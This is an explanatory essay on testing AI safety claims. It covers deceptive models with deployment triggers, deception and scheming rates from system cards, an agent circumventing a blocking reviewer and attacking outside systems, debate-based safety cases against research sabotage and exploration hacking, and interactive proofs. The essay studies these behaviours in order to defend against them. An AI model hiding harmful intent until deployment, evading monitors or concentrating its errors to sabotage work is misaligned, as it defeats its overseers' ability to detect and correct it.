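The hardest case for any test is a model that intends harm but behaves well until it sees a sign that it has been deployed. Hilton's example, mentioned earlier, is a model that keeps checking whether it is 2032 yet. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but other details would no longer fit, and an intelligent model would probably notice. Replayed conversations don't help either, because they all date from before 2032.

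Xu replies that even a very good deceiver makes mistakes. Suppose the model mistakes a test for deployment on one input in a billion, then acts harmfully a tenth of the time, and the judge catches a tenth of those actions. Its failure probability under the test distribution is 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻¹¹. Naive sampling would almost certainly miss this, because it would take about 100 billion runs to produce one failure on average. But a method for estimating tiny probabilities might detect it. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 and still reveal the problem, if a harmless model's probability was far lower.

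That condition depends on C. If C is "the agent deletes a file the user wanted", harmless models will trigger it by accident far more often than once in 100 billion runs, and the deceptive model won't stand out. Wu and Hilton therefore call for a definition of catastrophe so demanding that no model could meet it by accident, such as carrying out a complete plan to build a weapon. The judge can still spoil the comparison by wrongly flagging harmless actions. If it flags one in 10 billion, those false alarms outnumber the deceptive model's slips by ten to one. A demanding definition also leaves out lesser harms that a deceptive model might cause.

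The model must also have some chance of being fooled, which is why Xu, Wu and Hilton all want a wide D. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't fake convincingly, such as the name of the president in 2032. With five such details and a 1% chance of getting each one right, one document in 10 billion would be convincing throughout. Testers would never find that document by sampling. An estimator that used the model's internals might detect that several neurons each respond to one correct detail and that harm follows when all of them fire, even without a document that makes them all fire.

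When Hilton presented this, an audience member asked why the failure probability under an ordinary distribution should be evidence about the failure probability under an adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same problem, since somebody always has to come up with plausible situations. This is a fair comparison of the methods, but in making it Hilton concedes the objection. A low estimate is reassuring only about situations to which D gives some probability.

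Xu admits that this leaves a gap. A deceptive model might correctly predict that it will meet a particular input x with a good opportunity for harm, while the testers either don't know about x or can't produce it. The model might choose a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will solve one day, or rely on an obscure forecast of how society will develop. Even a perfect estimate under the testers' D would then miss the danger.

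Hilton has a partial answer for the cryptographic case. Testers may be able to describe a distribution they can't sample from, such as "all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", and an estimator might be able to work from the description. But the testers would first have to suspect that kind of trigger. For the general case, Xu hopes to build estimators that capture as much information about future inputs as the model does, so that any prediction the model makes about those inputs also enters the estimate. Until someone builds such an estimator, it is safer to limit the system's permissions.

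## Judging a claim that someone else makes

Most people who rely on a safety claim did not run the test behind it. They read a failure rate in a *system card*, the document a developer publishes about how it tested a model, and have to work out what the rate supports. It helps to ask these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one makes the later arithmetic irrelevant:

1. Which version of the model did the developer test, with which instructions and safeguards?
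2. Where did the inputs come from?
3. What counted as a failure, and who or what judged it?
4. How many runs were there, and were they independent?
5. What upper bound do they give?
6. How many times will people use the system?

### Three published rates

Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 anti-scheming study in which Schoen and colleagues report no misgrading by o4-mini AS in 2,800 runs. *Scheming* means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, and o4-mini AS is a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against it. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper bound on the misgrading rate is about 0.11%, so the result is consistent with as many as about 1,070 failures in a million comparable tasks. The one-line citation gives the version and the number of runs but not the inputs or the judge, so a reader has to consult the study to find out which tasks are comparable.

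OpenAI's (2024) system card for its reasoning model o1 reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of responses as deceptive. The count was 180 of 102,443, which is closer to 0.18%. The upper confidence bound is 0.20%, so sampling error hardly matters. The main uncertainty is whether the rate applies to o1 in real use. OpenAI gives the rate as o1's but describes the responses as coming from o1-preview, an earlier version, and the prompts were synthetic, not real ChatGPT conversations.

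The judge was GPT-4o, which was 92% accurate on a small set of deceptive and honest examples. We can't tell from that figure alone how many failures it misses. If half the examples were deceptive and every error was a deceptive example judged honest, it caught 84% of the deceptive examples, and the true failure rate would be about 0.21%. If only a tenth were deceptive, the same accuracy could mean that it caught 20% of them, and the true rate would be about 0.9%.

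The flags also include many cases that few people would call deception. In 91 cases the model left something out because of a policy it had made up, and another 46 cases were relatively harmless. The other 43 were "intentional hallucinations", mostly invented references. If C includes only those 43, the rate is 0.04%, or about 420 in a million prompts. OpenAI also found no case among the 102,443 prompts in which o1 deceived a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. This gives an upper bound of about 29 in a million for failures that this monitor can recognise.

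The launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, lists a rate of 0.00% on an internal circumvention benchmark, compared with 0.29% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table doesn't give sample sizes, but if the 0.29% is a plain share of runs, Sol had at least 339 runs, because one failure in fewer runs would round to 0.30% or more. If Astra also had 339 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.9%. With 10,000 runs, it would be 0.03%.

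OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what appears to be the same test. Each run begins just after a second model, Auto-review, has blocked a command from the tested model. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and exploited a weakness in the set-up in 0.3%. Sol's failure rate is therefore 5% or 0.3%, depending on C. After OpenAI slightly updated the test, Sol's rate of attempts rose from 5% to 7.3%. Astra made no attempts in either version.

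Every run begins with a refusal, so the bound is per refusal, not per task. If one task in 100 involved a refusal, a bound of 0.9% per refusal would be about 0.009% per task. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training finished, so it can't have trained Astra on the test.

Astra also has several rates of 0.0% in a test of realistic office work. Its rate of disrupting a service was 0.0% without instructions to ask for approval, and 0.3% with them. The test was probably too small to distinguish the two rates, since the instructions are unlikely to have caused disruptions. OpenAI warns, in a note added six days after release, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

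Where developers do give counts, anyone can calculate the bound. The Astra rows below come from its system card:

| Failure | Failures / runs | 95% upper bound | Not excluded in a million comparable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini AS misgrades | 0 / 2,800 | 0.11% | 1,070 |
| Monitor flags an o1 response as deceptive | 180 / 102,443 | 0.20% | 1,990 |
| Astra falsifies data labels | 17 / 10,000 | 0.25% | 2,550 |
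| The same, when told of the harm this would do | 0 / 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| Astra attacks outside systems in a simulation, with internet access ruled out | 2 / 500 | 1.3% | 12,500 |
| Monitor flags serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 34 / 54,218 | 0.08% | 835 |
| An Astra agent acts wrongly on misleading hints | 0 / 151 | 2.0% | 19,600 |

OpenAI gives the last of these rates as 0.00%, although a single failure in 151 tasks would have made it 0.66%. The test isn't precise enough to justify two decimal places.

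"Comparable" is a strict condition. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the simulated attacks, Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. Instructions that ruled it out more explicitly cut the rate thirtyfold. Apollo Research, which ran the data-label test, doesn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence either way, partly because the model often remarked that it was being tested.

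The bound also depends on whether the runs were independent. In a test of malicious emails, an attacking program refined its messages using the agent's responses and had no success in 2,638 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 0.11%. But they formed only 100 chains, and counting each chain as one trial raises the bound to 3%.

### Testing a claim without trusting the developer

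So far the developer's counts have been taken as honest. A checker who doubts them can still test a distributional claim, provided that the developer fixes the weights before the checker draws the samples:

1. Both sides agree on D, C and the number of runs.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic *commitment* to the weights, such as a hash. This is a short code that in practice no other set of weights will match.
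3. The checker draws the prompts from D and picks the random numbers that the model will use to sample its answers.
4. The developer returns the answers, with proof that the committed weights produced them.
5. The checker judges the answers and counts the failures.

If the developer saw the prompts first, it could add a filter for those prompts and pass with any model. Similarly, a developer who chose the random numbers could run each prompt ten times and send the best answer, which would make a failure rate of 1% on every prompt look like 10⁻²⁰. With the steps in this order, a model that violates the claim passes with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if its developer is dishonest.

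Step 4 is unnecessary if the checker can run the weights. Otherwise, step 4 requires what *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes as a *proof of inference*, which certifies that a given model produced a given output from a given input. *VRMaaS* (2026) combines existing cryptographic tools of this kind, including binding to fixed weights, and applies them to reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Customers need the same assurance after the test, because a developer could pass the test with one model and sell another.

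A single failing input refutes a worst-case claim, and the checker can confirm the failure by running the committed model once. Showing that no failing input exists is harder, because no single run can establish it and a malicious trainer can plant a defect that nobody can efficiently detect. A formal proof covers every input, but it may contain more cases than anyone could check. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some true worst-case claims have no short proof.

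### Proof by questioning

A checker who can ask questions can do better than one who only reads. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover it does not trust. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the idea to 1985 and gives the two requirements. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with small probability.

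*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines soundness to mean that, for every false statement and every possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ. This probability is over the verifier's own random choices, not over a distribution of inputs.

A small example shows how questions can replace an exhaustive search. Suppose a model reads two bits, x₁ and x₂, and fails only when both are 1. The formula g = x₁x₂ equals 1 on the failing input and 0 on the other three, so its sum over all four inputs counts the failures. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime of about a million, so numbers wrap around when they reach it.

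1. The verifier asks for the sum over x₂ alone, as a formula in x₁. The true answer is x₁, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. That would expose the lie, so the prover has to send a different straight line, such as the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the line's value at x₁ = r. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the prover's line is right there with a chance of only about one in a million.
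3. The verifier repeats this for x₂, picks a second random number s, and calculates g(r, s) itself. Unless the prover has been lucky, its answers don't match.

The verifier fails to catch the lie about twice in a million attempts. This procedure, called the *sum-check protocol*, needs one round per input bit. For a model with a 128-bit input, the verifier would ask 128 questions instead of testing 2¹²⁸ inputs. The verifier would also need a suitable formula for the model and C, and usually a larger prime.

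The difficulty is that even an honest prover has to add up g over all 2¹²⁸ inputs, which nobody can do. The standard definition assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. *Doubly efficient* proofs, which *How to Avoid Debate* proposes for AI safety, also limit the honest prover's work.

### Checking a learned model, and checking its answers

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied interactive proofs to machine learning in 2021. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes their setting, *probably approximately correct (PAC) verification*, in which an untrusted learner offers a model and a verifier checks whether it is nearly as accurate as the best model in some class. The verifier needs few samples to measure the offered model's error rate, but it is hard to show that no other model in the class is much better.

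The verifier can do this with fewer labelled samples with the prover's help than it would need to learn such a model alone. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) includes this saving in the goal of the definition. The known protocols cover particular classes, such as certain Boolean functions, not language models. The guarantee also covers only average error over the distribution the samples come from, so a model that passes can still fail badly on rare inputs.

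In 2024, Amit and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*, which prove that their individual answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a fixed verifier interactively checks each answer the trained model produces. Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. The model answers 6 and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so none can be larger than 6. To prove an answer of 3, the model would need multiples of 84 and 30 that add up to 3, and none exist.

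The two halves of the guarantee have different quantifiers:

| Guarantee | Which inputs it covers | What a shift in the inputs can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly and proves it | Most inputs drawn from D | Make unproved answers more common |
| The verifier rejects proofs of wrong answers, except with its small soundness error | Every input, whichever model wrote the proof | Nothing |

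If the system releases only proved answers, a change in the inputs makes it less useful but no less safe. This is desirable for a safety claim, but it requires a verifier for the property being claimed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that both lines of work rely on verifiers designed by hand, and nobody has designed one for "this advice will not hurt anyone". A person could take the verifier's place, but the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, and people make mistakes.

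### A safety case that tolerates errors

Developers who can't prove every answer correct can argue that the remaining errors will not add up to a disaster. They can set this out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

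The company trains the agent by *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human, or a model that imitates one, decides who is right. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well are wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
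4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The distributional premise is the error rate in claims 2 and 3, which bounds the share of wrong outputs but does not identify them. For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, that every error does as much harm as it could, because nobody knows where the judging fails. They then argue that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent cannot commit that many in one run.

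Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 0.001 per action, and sabotage requires Z = 10 errors. The expected number of errors per run is one, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could keep the same average by concentrating its errors, making ten in one run out of ten and none in the rest, so sabotage could succeed in 10% of runs. The case therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as their average rate. The resets are meant to stop errors from accumulating across runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

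The case also assumes a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If no decision can lose more than ρ, the company retrains the agent every k decisions and there are T decisions in all, then the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term becomes negligible per decision as T grows. The second is the harm from continuing errors, which grows in proportion to use. With ε′ = 0.001 and a million decisions, it is about 1,000ρ. That may be acceptable if ρ is an afternoon of lost work, but not if ρ is the theft of the model's weights.

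Buhl and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. A system might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them (*exploration hacking*), which would undermine claim 1. They call the lack of a robust guarantee against this a major gap. A dishonest debater might also win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. They hope a new form of debate prevents such wins, but it gives useful answers only when small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the result. Training should average out human judges' random mistakes but not their shared biases.

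In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but the benefit has not carried over to settings where the debaters knew little or nothing more than the judges. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

Interactive proofs avoid one of these weaknesses. Claim 2 covers only systems that debate nearly as well as possible, so the case has to show that training produced such systems. An interactive proof remains sound whatever the prover does, even if it holds back its best strategies. But it works only for statements precise enough to check, and "this research paper contains no sabotage" is far too vague.

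In a high-stakes setting, claims 3 and 4 both fail, because a single error can cause serious harm before retraining can correct it. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding the debate over candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They expect this to help with claim 3 but only partly repair claim 4.
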